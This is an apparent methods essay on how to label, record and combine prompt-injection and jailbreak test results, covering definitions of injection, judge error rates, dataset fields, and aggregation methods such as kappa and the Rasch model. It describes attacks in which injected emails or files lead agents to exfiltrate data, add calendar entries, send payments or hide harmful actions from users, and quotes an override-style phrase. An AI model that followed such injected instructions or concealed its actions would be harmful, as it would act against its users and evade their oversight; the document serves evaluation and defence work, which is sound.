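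*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* defines injection by authorisation, so text in a tool's output counts as an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested.

Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recipe that gives an oven temperature and an email that asks an agent to send out customer data. Both contain instructions from outside sources. Following the recipe is legitimate if the user asked for help cooking it, but if the user asked for a summary of the email, sending out the data is not part of that task. Their full definition of an indirect injection also requires the agent to have followed the instruction, so it depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on what the user authorised.

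SC Media reports that OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Because this definition is based on effect, read literally it could include an honest but confusing question, and it excludes an attack that the model ignored. To apply it, an annotator needs the model's response and some knowledge of what the developer intended. The formal definition by Damianakis and Psounis also makes success depend on a particular model, context and judge.

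The same email can count as a prompt injection under one definition but not another. Suppose Sanchez mistakenly believes the company rule exists, and the user has asked only for a summary.

| Definition | Facts needed beyond the text | Needs a target model? | Does the contract email qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's intent | Why Sanchez wrote it | No | No |
| Lack of authorisation | What the user and the company allow | No | Yes |
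| Effect on a model | What the model did and what it should have done | Yes | Yes if it sends the reply, no if it doesn't |

"Malicious text" can therefore be a coherent category without a target model, but the label describes more than the text. A label based on intent also describes the author, while one based on authorisation also describes the setting in which an agent reads the text. "Unauthorised" is a better name for the second kind, because an honest person can make an unauthorised request.

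Text that people can't interpret is a partial exception. An annotator must understand the instruction in a text before assigning an authorisation label. A machine-optimised string with no plain instruction may mean nothing to a human reader, so the annotator would have to find out what its creator wanted or test it on a model.

### When is the text enough?

Text-only labels can still be useful in practice. An email that tells an assistant to abandon its instructions is suspicious for almost any user, so a filter can often recognise it without knowing the user's request. The filter doesn't need to catch every attack if other defences handle the rest. If it only sends suspicious messages for a slower check, a false alarm delays a message but doesn't block it.

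Quoted attacks are hard to tell from real ones because they contain the same words, and they produced many of the false matches in the web study's crawl of ordinary pages. But Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 99% of the matches from the two services that index servers, partly because they counted every match in a response header as an injection. Headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, rarely contain quotations from articles, so the location of the text can help a filter distinguish quoted attacks from real ones with the same wording.

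A filter that flags an attack quoted in a security article is wrong about the author's intent, which was only to inform readers. The warning may still be useful, because a weak model asked to summarize the article might follow the quoted attack and do something the user didn't request.

Security training material causes a similar problem, but better training data can reduce the false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* tested a text classifier on NotInject, a collection of harmless texts that contain words common in attacks. The classifier flagged 65.2% of them at first and 0.6% after its training data included other examples from the same collection. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.770 to 0.730 on one set of indirect injections. A manual that quotes a complete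 attack is probably harder to classify than a text with only a few suspicious words.

Legitimate instructions are a problem mainly for filters that define injection broadly. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) includes a case in which a user named a recipe document in a request and wanted its ingredients for a grocery list, but a filter removed harmless content from the document. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of legitimate documents, mostly those with instruction-like language, such as technical manuals.

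Meta's narrower rule avoids this problem in principle, but even an explicit override can be legitimate. For example, a user might write "ignore my earlier instructions and use this template" in a document, then ask the assistant to follow that document.

Training on harmless examples that closely resemble attacks can also help a text-only filter. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* trained a simple classifier that reads only the latest tool output. At first, it flagged 81% of harmless notices formatted like the attacks. After training on similar notices, it flagged only 4% in applications it had seen during training.

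The classifier still needed data from the application where it would run. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks when the researchers set its threshold using normal traffic from those applications, but only 38% when they kept the threshold from earlier applications.

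## What to write down for each test

If a text gets a positive outcome label on one model and a negative one on another, the models may have behaved differently, or the judges may have made different decisions about similar responses. A dataset should preserve differences between models, but its maker should try to reduce judges' mistakes. The labels look the same in both cases, so the dataset also needs a record of how each test worked.

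### Different models or different judges

Suppose Model A adds the workshop from the earlier example to the user's calendar, while Model B only mentions in its summary that the email asked for this. One judge correctly records that the email succeeded against A and failed against B. Another judge mistakes B's summary for compliance and records two successes, so the second judge's labels don't show that the models behaved differently.

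If the dataset includes the model's responses, anyone can give the same response to several judges, and any disagreement must come from the judges. Without the responses, a tester has to run the model again and may get a different result.

Two judges can also disagree without either being wrong. One may check only whether an agent took a harmful action, while the other also requires the agent to hide it from the user. So the record should describe the success criterion separately from the judge that applied it.

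### Two judging procedures

The Arena, the public contest described earlier, checked actions and replies separately. According to Dziemian and colleagues, a program checked whether the agent had taken the scenario's harmful action, such as a particular tool call, shell command or click. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including concealment. An attack had to pass both checks in 32 of the 41 scenarios. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

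The language model judge did not see the injected text, which made it harder for an injection to influence both the judge and the agent. If the program looks for one exact tool call, it can miss an agent that causes the same harm in another way.

Dziemian and colleagues chose a passing threshold of 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the Arena's data. They describe a passing score as one that exceeds 7, but in their example scoring guides, a 7 is a success. A response that scores exactly 7 could therefore get either label. If a dataset includes the scores, its users can apply a different threshold later.

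The choice of criterion also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also met the response criteria, which gives an attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5%, and only about 24% of its harmful actions met the response criteria, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's if an attack must also meet the response criteria, but only about eight times Opus's if the action alone counts.

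Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of 271,588 attempts, so about three quarters have no verdict. The attack success rates count the unsubmitted attempts as failures. Most probably did fail, since participants had a reason to submit successes, but a dataset of individual texts should mark them "not judged".

In an October 2026 study comparing successful and failed injections, Gupta and Tembey used the language model GPT-5.6-luna to judge each response twice. In one pass, the judge compared the response directly with what the injected text requested. In the other, it first checked whether the user's task could explain the response, then looked for signs of compliance. Each pass produced a verdict (yes, no or unclear), a confidence score, a short explanation and up to three exact quotations from the response.

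A case went to a separate adjudication pass if the two verdicts differed, either was unclear or either had a confidence score below 0.8. It also went to adjudication if a program found that the quoted evidence was missing, inexact or inconsistent with the verdict. The adjudicator received the case and both verdicts but made its own decision. It handled 645 of 4,000 cases, or 16%.

The quotations make it easier for a person to check a verdict, but the same model judged each response both times, so it could have made the same mistake twice. The 84% of cases that did not go to adjudication may still include errors, and Gupta and Tembey do not report how often the final labels match human judgments.

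### How often judges are wrong

Wei and colleagues measured the errors of eight judges before comparing jailbreaks across model versions. A professional labeling company classified 2,000 responses, 945 as jailbroken and 1,055 as safe. The table shows how six of the judges performed on these responses.

| Judge | Jailbreaks found (recall) | Positive verdicts that were correct (precision) | No usable verdict |
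|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | 23.3% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.9% | 96.4% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 69.3% | 94.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 97.1% | 0.05% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 96.7% | 1.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7% | 96.5% | 6.2% |

All six judges were usually right when they flagged a jailbreak, but some missed far more than others. At these error rates, if half of the attacks on a model succeeded, the measured success rate would be about 12% with the OpenAI moderation model as judge and about 44% with GPT-4o mini. A reader who didn't know which judge was used could mistake this gap for a difference between two target models.

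Missing verdicts can also distort the results. Wei and colleagues found that some judges refused to label responses about extreme violence or other severe content, and some open models misspelled the required label. Dropping the cases that judges refused to label may remove some of the most harmful responses from the data.

The precision figures come from a test set in which 47% of the responses were jailbroken, and they would be lower for a model that rarely fails. To see why, let p be the true success rate. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of successes it finds (the same as recall), and let c be its specificity, which is the share of failures it correctly labels as failures. Then:

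share of positives that are real = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The table applies this to an imaginary judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, using 1,000 tests on each model.

| True success rate | Successes found | False positives | Positives that are real | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 49% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 84% | 11.3% |
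| 50% | 475 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 98% | 48.5% |

With the same judge, about half of the positive labels are wrong for the most resistant model, compared with only about 2% for the most vulnerable one. Far more attacks fail against the resistant model, so false positives make up a larger share of its positive labels. GPT-4o mini's results on Wei and colleagues' test set imply a specificity of about 97.7%. If 2% of attacks truly succeeded, its precision would fall from 97% to about 44%.

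These errors can create false differences between models. If 1,000 texts fail on both Model A and Model B, the imaginary judge will give about 39 of them a positive label on one model and a negative label on the other. Repeated runs can make this worse. If one apparent success in ten runs is enough for a positive label, a text that never works still has an 18% chance of getting one, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

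Testers can correct an overall success rate if they know the judge's error rates. If m is the reported rate, then:

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the most resistant model in the table, this corrects the reported 3.9% back to 2%. At low rates, though, the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If that were 97% instead of 98%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.9%. The formula also can't identify which individual labels are wrong.

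Checking every positive by hand is therefore worthwhile for a resistant model. In the example, a person would read about 39 responses to remove about 20 false positives. For the vulnerable model, they would read 485 responses to remove 10, so checking a random sample of both positives and negatives would be a better use of time.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. If two judges had the same error rates as before but made independent errors, and a test counted as a success only when both marked it as one, about 98% of the positives would be real even at a true success rate of 2%. The two judges would find 90% of the real successes instead of 95%. If the second judge always repeated the first one's mistakes, only 49% of the positives would be real, the same as with one judge.

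A judge's error rates also depend on what the target model writes. In one test, Wei and colleagues added a defensive prompt and tried 500 cipher prompts on each model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the success rate rounded to zero on three models, so it marked at most two responses from each as successes. A false positive rate of 2.3% would have produced about 11. Clear refusals are probably easier to judge than partial or confused answers, so testers should measure a judge's errors on responses from each target model.

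### What to include in the record

A record should include the exact text, with its formatting and any hidden characters. The rewording experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell showed that two texts with the same meaning can have very different success rates. If a text is too dangerous to publish, the public record can instead include a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to find duplicate attacks. Two laboratories could compare hashes to confirm that they had tested the same text.

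The text's placement needs its own field, because the same injection can work as a button on a web page and fail as a link. The field should identify the email, page or tool result that contained the text, and its position there.

The record of the surrounding task should include the system prompt, the user's request, and what the user and operator allow, because the request alone may be ambiguous. In one task in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo*, a collection of results from that test environment, the user asks an agent to precisely follow the instructions in a file of landlord notices. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to a particular account. If the injection is in that file, a literal reading of the request would permit the payment, although the user almost certainly didn't intend it. Annotators need a clear statement of permissions to label such cases consistently.

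The record should list the tools available to the model and any defences around it. An agent without a payment tool can't transfer money, so the absence of a transfer isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

The record should give the model's exact version and the test date, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. It should also show whether the model reasoned before answering, how random its output was and how long its response could be. Gupta and Tembey give the exact revision of both models they tested. They turned off reasoning, removed randomness from the output and limited each response to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). More attacks might have succeeded with a higher limit.

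A record should give the number of runs as well as the number of successes, because results can change from run to run. It should count runs that ended in a technical error separately. Removing duplicates can erase these numbers. When participants tried a text more than once on the same model and scenario, Dziemian and colleagues kept only one copy, so their counts don't show how often such a text worked.

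The success criterion should be specific enough for another person to apply. The record should include the judge's program or model version, instructions, any threshold, individual scores and measured error rates. The instructions can affect the error rates even when the model stays the same. Wei and colleagues found that adding a definition of "jailbroken" reduced the number of successes the judge missed, while adding examples did not consistently help.

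Finally, the record should include who or what wrote the text, which model it first worked on, and whether anyone chose it for the dataset because it worked. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful rewrites, so they warn that their success rates are not estimates of how often attacks normally succeed. A reader who saw only the finished dataset could not tell that any attacks had been replaced.

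### A record for one email and two models

The table shows how a tester might record an invented test of the workshop email.

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Full workshop email, saved as text 17 | Same |
| Placement | Last sentence of an email returned by the mail tool | Same |
| Task | "Summarise this email" | Same |
| Permissions | Read email; no calendar changes without a request | Same |
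| Tools and defences | Mail and calendar tools; no filter | Same |
| Model version and test date | A 2.1, November 3, 2026 | B 4.0, November 3, 2026 |
| Reasoning and randomness | Reasoning off; default randomness | Same |
| Completed runs | 20 | 20, plus one that ended in an error |
| Successes | 6 | 0 |
| Success criterion | The calendar contains a new entry for the workshop | Same |
| Judge | Program that compares the calendar before and after; no errors in 40 hand-checked runs | Same |
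| How the text entered the dataset | Written to test harmless instructions; not selected for success | Same |

For both models, the presence label is positive and the authorisation label is that adding the entry would exceed what the user allowed. Model A followed the email in 6 of 20 runs, and Model B in 0 of 20. "0 of 20" is more informative than "resistant", because Model B could still follow the email in up to about 14% of runs (one-sided 95% bound).

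Most of the fields are identical, so a dataset maker could store the text and the setting once and link each test to them. The presence label would be stored with the text, the authorisation label with the combination of text and setting, and the outcome with each test. If the tester later changed the user's request, the text could stay the same, but the setting would need a new entry and both models would need new tests.

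### What public datasets store

The next table compares this record with the published descriptions of four datasets. The AgentDojo column refers to the collection by Stanford AIMS Lab.

| Field | Arena | LLMail-Inject | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Public for 95 attacks | Yes | Yes | Attacker's goal listed; wording in the agent's messages |
| Placement | Fixed for each scenario | In an email | In the user's prompt | In the agent's messages |
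| Surrounding task | Yes | Set by contest level | No surrounding application | Yes |
| Separate permissions field | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Model version | Name without a date | Set by contest level | Model name | Usually a dated name |
| Reasoning setting | Off, with three exceptions | None described | None described | None described |
| Runs | One per model in the rerun | Repeated submissions kept | One final response | One result per combination |
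| Judging | Program and response scores | Separate flags for each stage | Several judges' verdicts | Correct or incorrect |
| How texts entered | Sample of successful attacks | All contest submissions | Attack method named | User tasks paired with attacker goals |

None of the four descriptions includes a separate field for permissions. Readers can often infer the permissions from the original task, but not if someone copies a text into a new dataset without that task.

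LLMail-Inject has the most complete account of failed attempts. Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded a team identifier, timestamps and the flags for each stage with every submission. The contest received an average of about 2.2 submissions for each distinct prompt. Some of these repeats come from different levels, but researchers could group identical submissions from the same level to estimate how often a text works. They could also use the team identifiers to keep one team's similar attacks from appearing in both the training and test sets.

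JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreaks and model responses, is a better example of how to record judges' decisions. Its original records contain the request, the jailbreak prompt, the model's response and a yes-or-no verdict. Stanford AIMS Lab's version covers 2,001 items and ten models or other systems. It keeps the main judge's decisions separate from earlier ones, so researchers can compare judges on the same responses without running the models again.

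The AgentDojo collection covers 29 combinations of models and defences and 1,081 items. It has results for 74% of the possible pairs and marks the rest as unobserved, so readers won't mistake a missing test for a failed one. But the label "correct" is hard to interpret. GPT-4o averages 0.445 without a defence and 0.17 with an injection detector. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack, so the score probably fell because the agent could no longer complete some user tasks.

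The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* documentation avoids this ambiguity by listing three separate scores: how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and whether it avoids carrying out the attacker's task. Only the last can serve as an outcome label for an injection.

A dataset maker can base much of the record on an existing format. UK AISI's *eval logs* describes a general one that includes the task, the model, the creation time, the generation settings, and the input and output of each sample. Its status field distinguishes completed evaluations from those that ended in an error, and "success" there means that the evaluation finished. A dataset maker who copied this field into an outcome column would therefore label every completed test as a successful attack.

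## Combining results that differ between models

A separate record for each test keeps all the detail, but many users need a summary. A detector usually learns from one label per text, and a company choosing between models may want one number per model. Different rules for combining the same results can produce different summaries.

The invented results below cover six texts and four models. All six texts contain an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Each number is how many of ten runs succeeded.

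| Text | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the dataset maker counts a text as positive on a model if it succeeded in at least five runs. M1 then has one positive, M2 has two, and M3 and M4 have four each.

### Counting positives

The next table counts the texts that are malicious under each of four rules. The last two columns show the counts after the dataset maker adds a fifth model, either a weak one that follows all six texts or a robust one that follows none.

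| A text is malicious if | Texts | Count | With a weak fifth model | With a robust fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains an override attempt (presence) | A–F | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It is positive on any model | A–E | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| It is positive on at least three models | A, B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| It is positive on every model | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the presence count is independent of which models the dataset maker tests. Adding models can only raise the "any model" count and lower the "every model" count. A team that uses the "any model" count and adds a few models each year could therefore report a growing share of malicious texts without changing the texts.

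Using a percentage of models instead of a fixed number doesn't solve the problem. With four models, "at least three quarters of the models" gives the same result as "at least three models". Adding the robust model leaves B positive on only three of five models, which is below the threshold, so B loses its label.

Closely related models can also distort the count. If the dataset maker adds two more versions of M3 that give the same results as M3, the number of texts that are positive on at least three models rises from two to four. E is now included because it works on all three versions of M3, while D is still excluded even though it succeeded nine times out of ten on M4.

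The "any model" rule is also the most sensitive to judging errors, because each added model is another chance for a false success. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes, a text that never works has a 26% chance of at least one false success when run once on each of 15 models, and a 55% chance with 40 models.

### Why kappa can mislead

A dataset maker might want to know how much two models agree before combining their results. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two annotators:

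κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items that both annotators label the same, and pₑ is the share we would expect by chance, given how many positives each annotator assigns.

M1 and M4 have the same label for A, E and F, so pₒ is 3/6, or 0.5. M1 is positive on one text in six and M4 on four in six, which gives:

pₑ = (1/6 × 4/6) + (5/6 × 2/6) = 0.39

Kappa is therefore 0.11/0.61, or about 0.18, which would be very poor agreement between two annotators. But M1's only positive, A, is also positive on M4, so nothing in the results suggests that the two models are vulnerable to different attacks. M4 is easier to attack, and kappa counts this difference in robustness as disagreement.

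M3 and M4 are a better example of real disagreement. They have the same number of positives, but D works only on M4 and E works only on M3.

| Pair | Positive on both | Only on the first | Only on the second | On neither | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4 | A | – | B, C, D | E, F | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| M3 and M4 | A, B, C | E | D | F | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the highest kappa each pair could have given each model's number of positives. M1 and M4 agree as much as those numbers allow, yet their kappa is lower than that of M3 and M4.

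The difference between M3 and M4 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally vulnerable to E, all eight of its successes would occur on M3 only about 0.04% of the time.

The four groups of texts are more useful than kappa because they show that a team testing only M4 would find the one attack that works on M1 but miss E, which works on M3.

### When there is one true label

Kappa and a widely used method for combining annotators' answers are both designed for annotators who are trying to answer the same question. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The method estimates how often each observer makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

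The method assumes that each item has one true label. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the method, describes two steps that the program repeats:

1. Use the current estimates of the annotators' error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate the annotators' error rates again.

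Weighting judges by their error rates suits judges that read the same response and apply the same success criterion. Suppose that half of all responses are successes. Judge X flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, while Judge Y flags 60% and wrongly flags 20%. If they disagree, a simple vote is tied. With these error rates, the response has a 90% chance of being a success if only X flagged it, and a 24% chance if only Y did.

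The method usually needs at least three judges to estimate the error rates without any known answers. Its basic form also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if two of them use the same language model.

Target models don't fit the method's main assumption because they do not label the text. If a dataset maker treats M1 to M4 as annotators anyway, and starts from the share of models on which each text is positive, the method classifies only A and B as true attacks. It rates M2 as a perfect annotator, and estimates that M1 misses half of the attacks and that M3 and M4 raise false alarms on half of the other texts. One of those supposed false alarms is C, which took over M3 seven times and M4 eight times.

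### A comparison with antivirus engines

Malware researchers have a similar problem. They often label files with VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with antivirus engines from more than 70 companies. The engines often disagree. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 93 papers that explained how they turned these results into one label. Of these, 82 used a threshold, and 50 counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it.

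Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. They used the results from 65 engines to see how often each file's combined label changed.

| Engines needed for a "malicious" label | Files whose combined label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Requiring two engines instead of one removed most of the instability. Engines reversed more than half of their individual label changes the next day. About two thirds of changes followed an update to the engine, but 15% happened with no recorded update.

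A stable label can still be wrong. To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues made 120 new malicious files by disguising the code of known ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. They ran each one on a virtual computer to confirm it still did harm. They also made harmless files, some disguised with the same tools. A threshold between 2 and 15 worked well when the harmless files were not disguised, but with disguised ones it had to be between 45 and 55 for at least 95% of the flagged files to be malicious. At that higher threshold, the engines caught only about half of the malware.

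An antivirus engine is more like a judge than like a target model. It inspects a file to check something that has one correct answer, such as whether the program locks the user's files when it runs. A target model is more like the computer that runs the program. If the program works on one operating system and fails on another, both results are correct, and we would learn little from a vote between the two computers.

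Some lessons about antivirus engines still apply to language models. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines whose labels were almost identical over time for 98% of the files, on average. They recommend treating such engines as ["redundant votes"] and giving them less weight. A dataset maker who wants to know how widely an attack works should likewise not count three versions of M3 as three independent models.

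### Estimating strength and robustness

Instead of voting, a dataset maker can estimate how strong each text is and how robust each model is. Item response models, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, do this for questions and students. The simplest kind is the Rasch model. For attacks, it can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

Here p is the chance that one run succeeds, s is the text's strength and r is the model's robustness. The value of s is the same for every target model, unlike the strength that Angell and colleagues measured. The chance p is 50% when s equals r, 73% when s is 1 higher than r, and 27% when s is 1 lower.

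*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this kind of model to computer security tasks that each AI agent attempted four times. It treats the number of successes as coming from repeated runs that each have the same probability of success, which also suits the ten-run table.

The next table shows the best fit for texts A to E, with strengths and robustness values in brackets. Only the differences between these values matter, so M4's robustness is set to zero. Each cell gives the predicted number of successes, followed by the actual number.

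| Text (strength) | M1 (5.7) | M2 (3.3) | M3 (0.4) | M4 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6.7) | 7.3 / 8 | 9.7 / 9 | 10.0 / 10 | 10.0 / 10 |
| B (2.8) | 0.5 / 0 | 3.8 / 6 | 9.2 / 8 | 9.4 / 9 |
| C (1.0) | 0.1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 6.5 / 7 | 7.3 / 8 |
| D (−0.1) | 0.0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 3.8 / 0 | 4.8 / 9 |
| E (−0.3) | 0.0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 3.3 / 8 | 4.3 / 0 |

F is missing because it never succeeded. The results put an upper limit on its strength but can't show how weak it is.

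The predictions for A, B and C are reasonably close to the actual results. For E, the predicted number of successes is slightly higher on M4 than on M3, but E succeeded eight times on M3 and never on M4. If the predictions were right, the chance of at least eight successes on M3 would be 0.3%, and the chance of none on M4 would be 0.4%.

D also fits badly, because its results suggest that M4 is easier to attack than M3, while E's results suggest the opposite. Without E, the best fit predicts 1.7 successes for D on M3 and 7.0 on M4. The actual results were 0 and 9, and chance could easily explain the difference.

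A common extension gives each text a third number, called discrimination, which controls how sharply its success rate falls as models become more robust. This doesn't help with E because the extension still puts the models in the same order for every item, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains.

The approach in that paper also places models and items on a two-dimensional map, and predicts more success when a model and an item are close together. E could then be near M3 and far from M4. But a map of six texts and four models would need 20 coordinates as well as the ten strength and robustness values. The table has only 24 results, so this approach needs a much larger dataset.

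If every model receives every text the same number of times, the Rasch model ranks the models in the same order as their average success rates. The Rasch model is more useful when some results are missing. Suppose testers ran only A and B on M2, and only C to F on M4. M2's success rate would be 75% and M4's would be 43%, so M2 would look easier to attack. If M1 and M3 had received all six texts, their results would show that M2 had received the stronger ones, and the Rasch model could adjust for this.

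### Evidence for and against a common scale

Researchers have fitted similar statistical models to jailbreaks. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) predicts jailbreak success from an effect for each model, an effect for each prompt, the attack strategy, and whether the prompt includes an image. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) takes a similar approach with 363 prompts and lets each model's vulnerability vary with the language and type of input.

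*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model with strength and discrimination to six safety tests. One test contains 1,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. Of the 77 models tested on it, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated safety still varied widely. Differences among the safest models depend on only a few failures, since a score of 99.9% means one unsafe response in 1,000.

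These studies cover jailbreaks and other safety tests. Published examples for prompt injections are hard to find, so it is unclear how well this kind of model would fit them.

There is some evidence that attacks have a similar order of difficulty across models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how many attempts it took to get each harmful request answered, and ranked the requests by difficulty on each model. The correlation between models' rankings was typically 0.6 to 0.8, so the same requests tended to be difficult on different models, but the order was far from identical.

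Other evidence suggests that a single scale leaves out a lot. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to eight tests and up to 192 language models. The Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, fitted significantly worse than the extended version on all eight tests. A single overall factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, while three factors explained 77%. This is partly because the tests measure different things, including truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. Most of the harmful prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

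Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found 41 pairs of models whose overall abilities a short test could not distinguish. The two models in a pair still had different results on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 items. Each model answered each item only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance or judging errors.

The kind of agent that is easier to attack may also differ between models. In the Arena, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents that use tools such as email, and 3.1% against agents that operate a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues report the opposite order for Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.6% for tool use and 1.1% for graphical interfaces. Participants chose their own targets, so differences in effort or skill may explain part of this reversal.

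### How the choice of texts affects the results

All of these methods depend on which texts are in the dataset. If a dataset maker keeps only texts that worked on M4, the dataset contains A, B, C and D but not E, so M3 appears to have three weaknesses instead of four. If they keep only texts that worked on M1, only A is left, and all four models look equally vulnerable.

A set of attacks that worked on weak models can make a strong model look safer than it is. Suppose 2% of the attacks collected from M4 work on M1, while 60% of those collected from M1 work when testers run them on M1 again. In a set with 900 attacks from M4 and 100 from M1, 7.8% succeed against M1. With 500 from each, 31% succeed, even though M1 hasn't changed.

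The Arena's sample has this kind of imbalance, since most of its attacks came from easily attacked models. All 276 Qwen attacks failed on Claude Opus 4.5, which by itself suggests a success rate below about 1.1% for similar attacks (one-sided 95% bound). But a set built only from those attacks would have missed the scenarios in which participants beat Opus by attacking it directly. The 1.1% limit is also probably too low, because it holds only if the 276 attacks are independent. Many may share a template or an author, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity.

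*CounterSteer* (2026) tested a defence against indirect injections by replaying attacks that people had developed against other models. It similarly warns that this test doesn't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the defence.

Dataset makers can reduce these problems by reporting success rates separately for attacks from each source model. They can also leave out a model's results on attacks that were included because they worked on that model. Neither step adds attacks that nobody has looked for, so rating a strong model also requires people or programs to attack it directly.

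### Choosing a rule for each use

The best summary depends on what the user wants to do with it.

| Use | What to use | Result for the six texts |
|---|---|---|
| Train a general detector | Presence labels | Six positives |
| Rate or compare models | Each model's success rate on the same texts | M1 13%, M2 25%, M3 55%, M4 60% |
| Share attacks with defenders | The "any model" rule, with results for each model | A to E |
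| Test a new version | Results for every text, including failures | Six texts to rerun |

If a detector's training data used the "any model" rule, F would be labelled benign even though it contains the same kind of override attempt as the other texts, so the detector would receive conflicting examples. Outcomes can still help a developer choose the detector's threshold, because missing A would be more serious than missing F. A detector built to predict attacks on one model needs that model's outcome labels instead. If users often authorise instructions in outside content, the detector also needs authorisation labels and access to the user's request.

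Each model needs its own attack success rate, with separate rates for different kinds of attack where possible. M4's 60%, for example, is an average of four texts that usually work and two that never do. Near-duplicate texts should get less weight, or one participant's template could dominate the rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly object to averaging safety tests, because several similar tests can give one behaviour too much influence.

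**Sharing attacks.** Requiring an attack to work on at least three models would leave out C, D and E, although each works well on at least one. Defenders also need to know which models each attack affects, so that M1's developer can start with A and M3's developer doesn't overlook E. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for individual test items, partly so that others can check whether each item measures what it should.

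**Testing a new version.** Estimated strengths can help a team decide which texts to run first. A run is most informative when success and failure are about equally likely. In the Rasch model, its information value is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. If the team expects the new version to be about as robust as M2, one run of B is about eight times as informative as one run of A, because A will almost certainly succeed. Results from similar models, which Helm and colleagues used to predict success rates, could provide the first estimate of robustness.

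General ability is a less reliable guide. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts jailbreak success from the gap in ability between an attacking model and its target. In the Arena, where people wrote the attacks, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and the relation was not statistically significant.

Choosing informative texts can save many runs. On three of the eight tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, about ten chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

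A short test like this estimates the new version's overall robustness, but it can miss unusual weaknesses. For a version like M2, the Rasch model predicts that E will succeed only 3% of the time, so the test would probably not include it. If the new version shares M3's particular weakness, E might succeed in eight runs out of ten. The team should also run a random sample of the texts that the short test left out.

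Results for individual texts can also reveal that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 stored prompts to 16 online model services and compared the results with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. A dataset that stores only one combined label per text can't support this check, because it doesn't show how each model responded.
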